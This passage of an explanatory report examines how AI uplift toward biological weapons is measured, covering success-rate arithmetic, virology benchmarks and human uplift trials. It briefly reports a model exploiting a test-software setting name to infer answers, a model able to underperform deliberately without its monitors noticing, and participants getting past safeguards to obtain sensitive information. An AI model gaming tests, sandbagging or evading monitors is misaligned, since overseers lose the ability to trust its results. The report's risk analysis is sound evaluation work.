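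Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the pattern may come from averaging people of different ability. In either case, the simple product would underestimate people's odds of success. Correcting mistakes may help less in a laboratory, where a mistake can waste days of work and materials.

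### Ratios, odds and differences

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with it. Researchers can describe this gain in three ways. The table shows all three for this example and for a much rarer success.

| Measure | 20% without AI, 40% with it | 0.1% without AI, 0.2% with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio: one success rate divided by the other | 2 | 2 |
| Odds ratio: one set of odds divided by the other | 2.67 | 2.00 |
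| Absolute difference: one success rate minus the other | 20 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.67, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. Anyone who reads that as a risk ratio will think AI nearly tripled the success rate, when it only doubled it. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare. The risk ratio can also mislead, because a high starting rate limits how large it can get. If 60% of people succeed unaided, it can't exceed 1.67, even if everyone succeeds with AI.

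If AI doubled one person's 0.1% chance of success, that person would still almost certainly fail. The doubling can matter more across many people, depending on how many would try. The retry formula, with people in place of tries, gives the chance that at least one of them succeeds. AI would raise that chance from 1% to 2% for ten people, and from 63% to 86% for 1,000. Amodei reasons this way in the essay quoted by Transformer, when he warns that among many malicious people "sooner or later one of them will do it".

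Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the absolute difference because he wants to count people. He considers an AI system that raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can do a demanding laboratory task from 1% to 11%. His model assumes about 20 million people with such degrees, so two million more would have the skill. This is an elevenfold increase, but he could not calculate the two million from that ratio alone. He then multiplies by the share who would try in any year, which he puts at well below one in a million. His forecasts of harm depend on further judgements like this one.

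### What a measurement has to deliver

A useful measurement needs a success rate for each step among the people who reached it. A single pass rate for the whole task can hide progress. When Hong and colleagues measured progress step by step, they found effects of LLMs that their all-or-nothing measure missed.

The average number of completed steps doesn't show how often an agent finishes a long task. Two agents can have the same average if one usually gets stuck at the same late step while the other either stops early or finishes. Anterola and colleagues report what may be an example, from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. Ten runs each are too few to be sure that the difference is real.

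Researchers also need to find the step that most limits the whole task. They could record where each person stopped, then give another group the result of the suspected bottleneck and see how many more complete the task. In the six-step example, supplying the result of the 2% step would raise the chance of finishing from 0.06% to 3.1%, while supplying any other step's result would only double it. If people with AI still fail at the bottleneck as often as people without it, AI isn't helping with the step that matters most.

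Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for biological risk that would apply when AI raised the estimated chance of success by a fixed ratio, such as twofold, but only if the gain came from the stages that limit overall success. Without that condition, a large gain on the easier steps could trigger the threshold while success remained almost impossible. They acknowledge that nobody can apply the threshold yet, because there are no estimates of how much AI helps at each limiting stage.

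## Question sets that test unwritten knowledge

Measuring how much AI helps at each stage of a laboratory task takes many volunteers and months of work, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are automatically marked question sets. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biological-risk tests that leading developers reported. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

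A general biology exam is a poor test of unwritten knowledge. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the common objection that a model's high score in a contest such as the Biology Olympiad shows only that it can repeat what anyone could have Googled. Newer question sets therefore cover things that specialists know from experience and have not published.

### How specialists write the questions

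TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is a good example of this method. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each procedure, they came up with three realistic mistakes and described how each made the experiment fail. The test-taker has to find and correct the mistake. After other experts independently reviewed it, the set had 52 procedures and 156 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

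In other sets, the test-taker picks the true statements from a list. An invented example describes a baker who feeds a sourdough starter once a day. The starter has grey liquid on top, smells of nail-varnish remover and barely rises. Which of these statements are true?

- It needs feeding more often.
- The grey liquid means that it has spoiled.
- A stiffer mixture would ferment more slowly.
- Moving it somewhere warmer would be enough to revive it.

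The first and third are true. Under the strictest marking, someone who picks only the first gets nothing.

A question setter would reject this example because many bakers have explained hungry starters online. One way to check that a search doesn't reveal the answer is to let experts use the internet during the test. Developers also use the experts' scores as a baseline for comparison with a model.

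The setters then keep the questions private, since a model trained on them could have memorized the answers, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. Ho and Berg complain that developers describe most of their unpublished tests in so little detail that readers have to take the results on trust, even though a developer may have an incentive to test too little or under-report what it finds. They accept that some secrecy is justified, because details could help an attacker, but they doubt that this explains all of it.

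### OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific's set

OpenAI built its "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" set with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work. The set has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and covers five stages in creating a biological threat.

The set contains two types of question. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that finding the answer would mean tracking down a paper's author or knowing the right people. Almost by definition, these questions test what Collins calls relational knowledge, since the right person could answer them over the phone. The troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers that only people who have tried the procedure themselves would know.

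OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert scores for this set. The 80th-percentile expert among the scientists with doctorates scored 63%. The consensus score, which OpenAI calculated by marking the experts' most common answer to each question, was 80%. A group can score much higher than most of its members this way, because it gets full credit for a question even if only seven of twelve experts choose the right answer.

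Guessing also inflates these figures. Someone who knew the answers to half the questions and guessed the rest at random would average 62.5%, almost exactly the 80th-percentile expert's score.

In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% mark, and none beat 80%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Sol had reached 79.2% and GPT-6 Luna 69.2%. OpenAI scored each model's most common answer over 32 attempts. With so few questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Sol's score is not meaningfully below the 80% mark.

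The more capable GPT-6 Astra scored lower than either, at 63.3%, because it refused or sidestepped many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or evasions out of 60 questions, so Astra answered about 86% of the other 44 correctly. That is a better estimate of what it knows than either published figure if the questions it refused were no harder for it than the others. But it presumably refused the most sensitive questions, which may well be harder.

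### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical virology. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A person or model must select every true statement and no false ones to get the question right. SecureBio chose methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous.

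The baseline comes from 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas with internet access. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, as its threshold for the test.

The experts' average of 22% is low largely because an answer earns credit only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert has a 78% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 23%. Someone with a 90% chance on each statement would get all six right 53% of the time. A model that more than doubles the experts' score may therefore be only moderately better at judging individual statements.

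One clear advantage of all-or-nothing marking is that guessing hardly helps. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right set about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Ho and Berg point out that this format was harder for models than ordinary multiple choice or written answers to the same questions.

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026 and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and OpenAI reports 55.8% for Astra.

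Some developers use only the questions that do not need an image, so their results are not comparable with scores on the full test. Reflection had to leave out 172 of the 279 questions in its version, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the rest. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used 101 text-only questions to test an open-source model. The model did no better than other open models but still roughly matched the human experts, so expert-level scores on this kind of question are no longer limited to the most advanced systems.

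### Finding the fault in a procedure

The research organisation FutureHouse built ProtocolQA by introducing serious errors into published procedures. Each question describes the bad result and asks how to correct the procedure. The original set is multiple choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers, which makes them harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline.

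The table shows Astra's results on OpenAI's four tests. The last column leaves out the questions Astra refused. It is calculated from the two published scores, assuming the lower one counts every refusal as wrong.

| Test | OpenAI's expert mark | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right | Astra, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gryphon set | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% |
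| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% |

ProtocolQA is the only one of the four question sets on which Astra scores below the experts regardless of how refusals are counted. This seems odd at first, because ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures that a model has probably read, while TroubleshootingBench uses private ones.

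Part of the explanation is that the experts' scores differ more between the two tests than Astra's lower scores do. Experts scored 54% on ProtocolQA and 36% on TroubleshootingBench, while Astra's lower scores were 41% and 48%. Experts do well on procedures that everybody in the field uses, but worse on a colleague's personal version with several steps changed. Astra may have beaten them on TroubleshootingBench partly because the procedures were unfamiliar to the experts.

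The marks also depend on small groups of experts. Only twelve took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile is effectively the second- or third-best score. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI's 2025 model card describes the 54% mark as a consensus score and gives the median expert's score as 42%, while the Astra card describes the same 54% as the 80th percentile. Under either description, Astra scores close to the median expert.

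Still, the rise in TroubleshootingBench scores is hard to dismiss. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below the 36.4% mark. A year later, Astra, GPT-6 Sol (45.3%) and even GPT-6 Luna (38.6%) scored above it, on procedures that had never been online.

SecureBio also has a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with text-only questions modelled on the VCT. It covers laboratory work with a few human pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. Zhang and colleagues, who gave several of these tests to novices with AI, say its topics include controlling contamination and interpreting results. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, again higher than every expert.

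Two earlier models scored higher than GPT-5.5, but SecureBio's comparison excludes questions that a model refused to answer. One of the two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, refused more than 90% of the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have done on the questions it refused.

### Can a written question test tacit knowledge?

Somebody has written down the answer to each of these questions, so a model that passes has shown at most weak tacit knowledge. A person could get full marks in a written exam about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle.

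Ho and Berg agree that multiple-choice tests generally do not measure somatic knowledge, and think researchers would need physical trials to settle the matter. The VCT goes slightly further than the others because it uses images to test whether a model can interpret what a trained person would see. But someone who knew what was important took those pictures, while a beginner at the bench has to decide what to photograph.

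One reply is that a lot of what stops novices may be exactly the weak kind. The laser builders whom Collins studied were defeated by the length of a wire, which a single sentence could have put right. In SecureBio's ranking of laboratory skills, manual technique takes days or weeks to learn and diagnosing new failures takes years. If that ranking is correct, the written tests concentrate on some of the slowest skills to acquire and leave out one of the quickest. (SecureBio wrote both the ranking and several of the tests, so it is not surprising that they fit together.)

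Ho and Berg add that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses consider hands-on skill important but do not single it out as the main obstacle. This evidence is weaker than it seems because experts can overlook their own manual skill, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews suggested. Ho and Berg also make the more modest point that not all tacit knowledge is somatic. Anyone who has argued that tacit knowledge in general is the barrier should be at least somewhat more worried when models beat experts on these tests.

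On balance, the reply seems right about people who can already handle the equipment, such as a biology graduate moving into a new area. They mostly lack detailed knowledge and skill at diagnosing problems, and models now do well on questions about both. A written test can't show whether good advice would be enough for a complete beginner.

### Questions that only an expert would ask

Even for weak tacit knowledge, these tests make the model's task easier than it would be in a real laboratory, because the expert who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, chosen the relevant details and described them in the right terms. The sourdough question mentions the feeding schedule, the grey liquid and a particular smell. A new baker might write only that the starter "smells off" and ask whether to throw it away.

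The problem is worse when beginners don't know what they did. The technician who started her timer late would not have mentioned it to a chatbot, because she thought she had followed the protocol. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, by contrast, show the model the faulty step. Ho and Berg also argue that a real attacker could look up the correct published procedure for a ProtocolQA question, and they doubt that its artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk, because its questions are harder and deliberately draw on practical tacit knowledge.

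The tests may underestimate a model because they have no second turn. A good adviser who received a vague question would ask the baker how often they feed the starter, but these tests can't give a model credit for doing that. To measure this skill, researchers would need conversations with real beginners, or at least questions that beginners had written. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls more generally for tests that have clear controls and closely resemble the real situation, and criticises reliance on assessments that lack rigour or a sound theoretical basis.

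### Leaks, practice and underperformance

Even when testers keep the questions private, models that can browse the web during a test might find the answers there. When testing its 2025 open models, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used software to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged case.

OpenAI trained a version of its open models on experts' data about biological risk to find out what an attacker could get from them, and added more material on troubleshooting protocols on the advice of outside reviewers. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case. But if the training material resembles the test questions, part of the model's improvement may be skill at that type of question, which might be less useful to someone with an unusual problem at the bench.

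Test software can reveal information that the test is meant to hide. In a different biological test, on predicting which proteins would bind to a target, OpenAI hid from the model that exactly one of the five candidates was correct. Some interim versions of the model worked this out because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts and has retired the test.

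Models may also score below their true ability, usually because they refuse to answer, which is visible in the results. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it. The experiments pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so they are evidence of its ability rather than its normal behavior. Even so, a low score from a model with this ability is less reassuring than the same score from an older model.

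### When a test is used up

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the highest achievable that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Ho and Berg found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks, including the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA.

Developers sometimes use "saturated" more loosely. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models called the VCT saturated because the models had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, which could be the ceiling only if more than half of the questions were faulty. That is implausible for a test that experts had reviewed carefully.

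The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's more recent remark that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation. Even with every refusal counted as correct, Astra scored 63.5%, so there is still room to improve unless more than a third of the questions have bad answers. OpenAI has a better case for retiring the Gryphon set, where Astra's adjusted score is 90%. A test that models have passed at expert level may no longer help a developer decide whether those models have crossed a threshold, but it could still help measure how fast models improve.

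### What beating the experts means

These tests cover many of virology's narrow specialities. The VCT's organisers tried to allow for this by giving people questions from their own sub-areas, but a sub-area is still broad compared with one person's bench experience. Ho and Berg note that some of the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement. A low expert score could therefore mean that the experts had never used the method being tested, or that they reasonably disagreed with the marking scheme.

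Another problem is that, according to SecureBio, its experts often answer only part of a test. On World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about very rare knowledge, one person who did better than GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. With so few answers, luck can easily put someone at the top or bottom of the ranking.

Scientists who get stuck usually look for someone who has had the same problem, rather than an average virologist. The people who wrote these questions are good examples, since each knows the answer to their own. A model that beats every expert in the sample may therefore be no better than the best person to ask. But it offers decent advice on a very wide range of problems, at any hour and without introductions. For someone who has no access to specialists, or wants to avoid attracting their attention, that may be more useful than a slightly better answer from the right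 person.

### What a high score establishes

The table sets out how far the tests in this section reach into each kind of know-how.

| Kind of know-how | What a high score shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The model can apply published procedures and spot errors in them | Whether the user could have found the same thing with a search |
| Weak tacit | The model can supply many details and fixes that experts have not published | Whether a beginner would describe the problem well enough to get them |
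| Somatic: trained eye | The model can interpret some laboratory images | Whether a beginner would notice the problem and take a useful picture |
| Somatic: manual skill | At most, the model can describe good technique | Whether anyone could perform it after reading the description |
| Communal | Very little | Whether a team could fit its members' work together, with its own equipment |

The top two rows are good evidence that leading models can correctly answer questions about many undocumented details. This is a substantial finding because Sandbrink's prediction that AI assistants could supply such details was speculation in 2023.

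Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that the available tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did make that possibility hard to rule out. They also pointed out that the tests barely address an attacker's need for equipment and a place to work. Most usefully, they observed that a model that does badly on these questions probably cannot help a novice much, whereas a high score is compatible with a large effect or almost none. Leading models now outscore the experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer use the tests to show that a model is harmless.

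## Trials of people working at a screen

In screen-based uplift trials, people with an AI system and people with only the internet do the same written or computer tasks. Unlike benchmarks, these trials include a person who has to think of the question, decide whether to believe the answer and use it.

### How researchers set up the comparison

Four sets of trials have shaped the debate. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams at RAND play attackers and write a plan. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which individuals answered five separate planning questions. Anthropic has run planning trials on its own models and reports them in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each release. Zhang and colleagues used question sets and coding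 tasks instead of plans.

| Trial | People | Time allowed | What was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | Feasibility of a plan, from 1 to 9 |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | One five-hour session | Accuracy and completeness of answers, out of ten |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 in each group | Up to two days | Share of marks a plan earned |
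| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours a task | Correct answers and working solutions |

The control group must not use AI, which is hard to enforce. OpenAI had a supervisor watch its experts' screens. Zhang's team logged every query on its own platform but could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere. Most of the people answering the team's written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

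Time limits affect the result too. If a chatbot mainly saves people time searching, it will look most useful when time is short, and its advantage may shrink when people have a month. OpenAI's participants did not seem rushed, since all but two finished within the five hours, and those with GPT-4 were no quicker than the others.

Written plans need human markers, who might be more generous if they knew AI had helped. OpenAI therefore didn't tell its markers which answers had AI help, though they may sometimes have guessed. Zhang's team found that people with LLMs wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists, and an experienced marker could recognise that style.

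Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. At RAND, four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility and four security experts scored its operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, giving an overall score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average. The geometric mean gives lopsided plans a lower score than an ordinary average would, which makes sense when an attack has to be feasible in both respects.

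### The trials of 2024

RAND's main comparison involved 12 of the 15 teams. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two others also had an LLM from the summer of 2023. Plans made with an LLM scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for the others. If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory.

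Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what LLMs could then help with, but their data are too thin to support much confidence in that. The 95% interval implied by their test statistic runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 on a base of 3.5 would not be trivial. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards on and did not measure what information the models could have provided without them.

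The results of the three remaining teams depended heavily on who was in them. Two teams had little experience with biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked last and third from last even though they used an LLM. No equally inexperienced team worked without one, so there is no way to tell whether it helped them. The third team was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored highest, but its biology score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

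OpenAI tested more people, and tested them individually. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI also scored completeness, which was meant to capture whether an answer included the tacit details needed to carry out each key step. Those scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students. This is one of the few direct attempts to score tacit knowledge in a written answer, but OpenAI acknowledges that the gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down. Chatbots produce long answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not record it.

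None of these gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures, five tasks and two groups of people). At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of those would look significant by chance. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at that. It also argues that such corrections guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do more harm.

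Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people should use the RAND and OpenAI trials as a guide to designing better studies rather than treat them as definitive. That was right at the time. Finding no significant difference in a small trial is not good evidence that there is none, and the models tested are now several generations old.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In Anthropic's best-known result, from its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people with a general scientific background but no special expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had the model with its safeguards removed. Outside graders marked the plans against a detailed list of key steps. The internet-only group averaged 25% of the marks and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold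 uplift. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

A plan's mark does not measure how likely the plan is to succeed. Anthropic acknowledged this about an earlier trial, in which even the highest-scoring plan had errors that would have made it fail in practice.

In groups of this size, one unusual participant can also shift the ratio noticeably. If one of ten people in the control group had been an unusually good planner and had scored 90% instead of 20%, the control average would have been 32%, and the uplift would have fallen from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold. Anthropic also designed the trial, chose the marking scheme and decided what to publish. It had no obvious motive to exaggerate a finding that brought extra restrictions on its own product, but outsiders cannot inspect the plans, so readers have to take the number largely on trust.

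Later cards focus on experts. Anthropic reports that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts averaged 64% with AI and 37% without, a statistically significant 1.7-fold difference. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

The ratios of 2.53, 1.97 and 1.7 are not evidence of a decline, because the people and tasks changed along with the models. Experts also score higher without the model, which limits how large the ratio can be. The model closed about half the gap between the control group's score and full marks in the Opus 4 trial, and about 43% of it in the Mythos Preview trial, a much smaller difference than the ratios suggest.

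### Eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues wanted a trial with longer sessions and a choice of models, since a real user could compare different chatbots' answers. Participants with AI could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its Deep Research tool, several of Anthropic's Claude models, and other models.

Ten people without scientific or technical backgrounds answered six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without LLMs, so the comparison partly controls for differences in ability. The sets included the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, each with up to an hour and a half per question. Participants had six hours for World Class Biology and four for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Two other sets were computer projects with limits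 of five and 13 hours. Forty-seven people who could program did these, each assigned to work either with or without AI.

Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were. People with LLMs kept improving on most of the sets. The control group's scores barely moved after the early checkpoints, so more time with a search engine seems not to have helped them much.

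The headline result, that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in the success rate. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. If the 5% is right, the interval corresponds to a 12% to 27% success rate with LLMs. Even the low end is a large effect, but most answers were still wrong.

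| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with LLMs | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Below 25.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, all but molecular biology. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no LLMs. The trial shows that a novice with AI can outscore a specialist without it under these conditions, but it can't show how well a specialist would do with the same tools.

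Novices with LLMs did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the 13-hour virology project, where they averaged 53% and the control group 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone on that project received the main scientific paper it depended on, and Zhang's team suspects that this removed much of the LLMs' advantage because there was less left to find. If so, part of the uplift on the other sets came from finding explicit knowledge rather than from supplying tacit knowledge. But this is only one project, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of its instructions.

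The abstract says that 89.6% of participants with LLMs reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The researchers got this figure by counting people whose written comments mentioned no such difficulty, so someone who met a refusal, rephrased the question and forgot about it would count as having had no trouble. The figure still reflects poorly on the safeguards of mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been.

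### When the model does better alone

On most of the sets with available data, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, the novices averaged 25% and a model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions that includes ProtocolQA, the scores were 42% and 61%. Novices could have scored higher by copying the best model's answers.

A little arithmetic shows how a person can subtract from a model's performance. Let m be the chance that the model gives the right answer, k the chance that the user keeps a right answer, and c the chance that the user replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The user's chance of ending up right is

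m × k + (1 − m) × c.

Suppose the model is right half the time, and the user keeps 80% of its right answers but can correct only 5% of its wrong ones. The user then scores 42.5%, compared with the model's 50%. To match the model, they would have to correct 20% of its wrong answers, which would be hard for people who get about 5% of the questions right unaided. If they also word their questions poorly, so that the model is right only 40% of the time, their score drops to 35%.

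Users score lower than the model when they reject its right answers or ask in a way that gets worse ones. Accepting a wrong answer does not by itself put them below the model, since both are then wrong, but it misses a chance to do better. Several question sets use all-or-nothing marking, so a user who changes one item in a correct list loses the whole mark.

The participants' notes fit this account. According to Zhang's team, 83% of those with LLMs tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is awkward, since a careful person should check, but checking only helps if you can tell which source is right.

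Some of the gap arises because the researchers compared the novices with the best model, which they could identify only after marking all the answers. A novice could not have known in advance which model that would be. On the human pathogen test, the novices did about as well as the average model (41.3% and 41.1%).

They even beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%. Zhang's team takes this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended problems. The evidence is thin, because there were only 18 questions with one participant for each, so 28% would be only five correct answers. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants found that questions from it were online in full.

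If the gap is real, the measured uplift depends on the users as well as the model. The same novices could get more out of the same models by learning when to trust them. A developer who relies on a trial of inexperienced users should therefore allow for more skilled users later.

### What a screen can and cannot measure

The question sets leave participants less to do than one might expect, because they can paste the expert's question into a chatbot. About 80% of those with LLMs asked for a direct answer at some point. To that extent, the trial measures the model's own test score again, with some loss because a person relays the questions and answers. It is good evidence that novices can get weak tacit knowledge from these models when somebody gives them the right question.

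Participants in the planning trials have to do more, because they must decide what the problems are and in what order to tackle them. These trials therefore come closer to measuring planning judgement. But the outcome is an expert's opinion of a document, which can reflect a missing step but is unlikely to show that the writer has poor manual skills or would fail to notice a spoiled culture. Mouton and colleagues say that their scores cover planning only, and that carrying out a plan would probably be harder. OpenAI likewise warns that its tasks test access to information and not physical success.

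So neither kind of trial provides evidence about hands-on work or communal knowledge, though the RAND trial may provide some about communal knowledge because people worked in teams.

### Novices or experts?

Many of these trials recruited novices because there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, and that a country has 50 million adults, of whom 50,000 are trained biologists. That gives about 50 malicious novices and 0.05 malicious biologists. If AI raised the novices' chance of success from zero to 0.01%, the expected number of successes would rise by 0.005. Raising the biologists' chance from 1% to 5% would add only 0.002.

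Critics of the focus on novices argue that skilled people will benefit first. They know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model may remove their specific obstacles long before it can help a beginner complete a whole project. A developer who waits for novices to succeed would then recognise the risk late. Past attackers have included trained people, such as the graduates who ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior biodefence researcher.

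The trials don't show whether novices or experts gain more. OpenAI's experts improved their accuracy by over three times as much as its students did, which seems to support the critics, but the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. They were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended. Anthropic tested novices and experts on different tasks and with different models.

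Critics of novice trials are probably right about warning. Defenders have a point about numbers, but their calculation depends on success rates that nobody has measured. Both arguments apply best to biology graduates moving into a new area, because they can already handle the equipment and far outnumber specialists.

Experts are harder to study because they vary so much. Someone three years past a doctorate and someone who runs their own laboratory may both count as experts, and in a small trial chance could easily put most of the stronger ones in one group. One remedy is to compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, with half of them starting with AI. Zhang's team did something similar with its ten non-scientists. The two tasks must be equally hard. They must also not overlap, or people who start with AI will carry what they have learned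 into the task they do without it.

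## Trials in a working laboratory

Few researchers have tested whether AI improves people's hands-on laboratory work, because such trials need equipment, safety supervision and months of planning. Hong and colleagues describe most of the public studies before theirs as very small or short. One earlier study was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of the laboratory attempted a harmless task that takes about three days. None of them had worked in a wet lab before. They had to make ordinary laboratory bacteria take up a gene and produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1,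 an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Everyone worked separately with the same supplies and could try twice.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. With one success in the control group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people with AI had finished.

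After two attempts, four people with AI had completed all the steps and three of them had made proinsulin. In the control group, three had finished and two had made it. The published text is inconsistent about the control group. It reports one additional success on the second attempt, which would make two, but then gives a total of three out of five. The table of individual results shows that two more people finished on the second attempt, but a chemical test found proinsulin in only one of their samples. The same test narrows the gap on the first attempt, because one of the three people with AI who finished had no detectable proinsulin, leaving two confirmed successes with AI and one without.

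An expert also helped people who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt without leading them directly to the next step. This let the researchers observe more people in the later stages, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret, because advice on prompting could only help the group that had a model.

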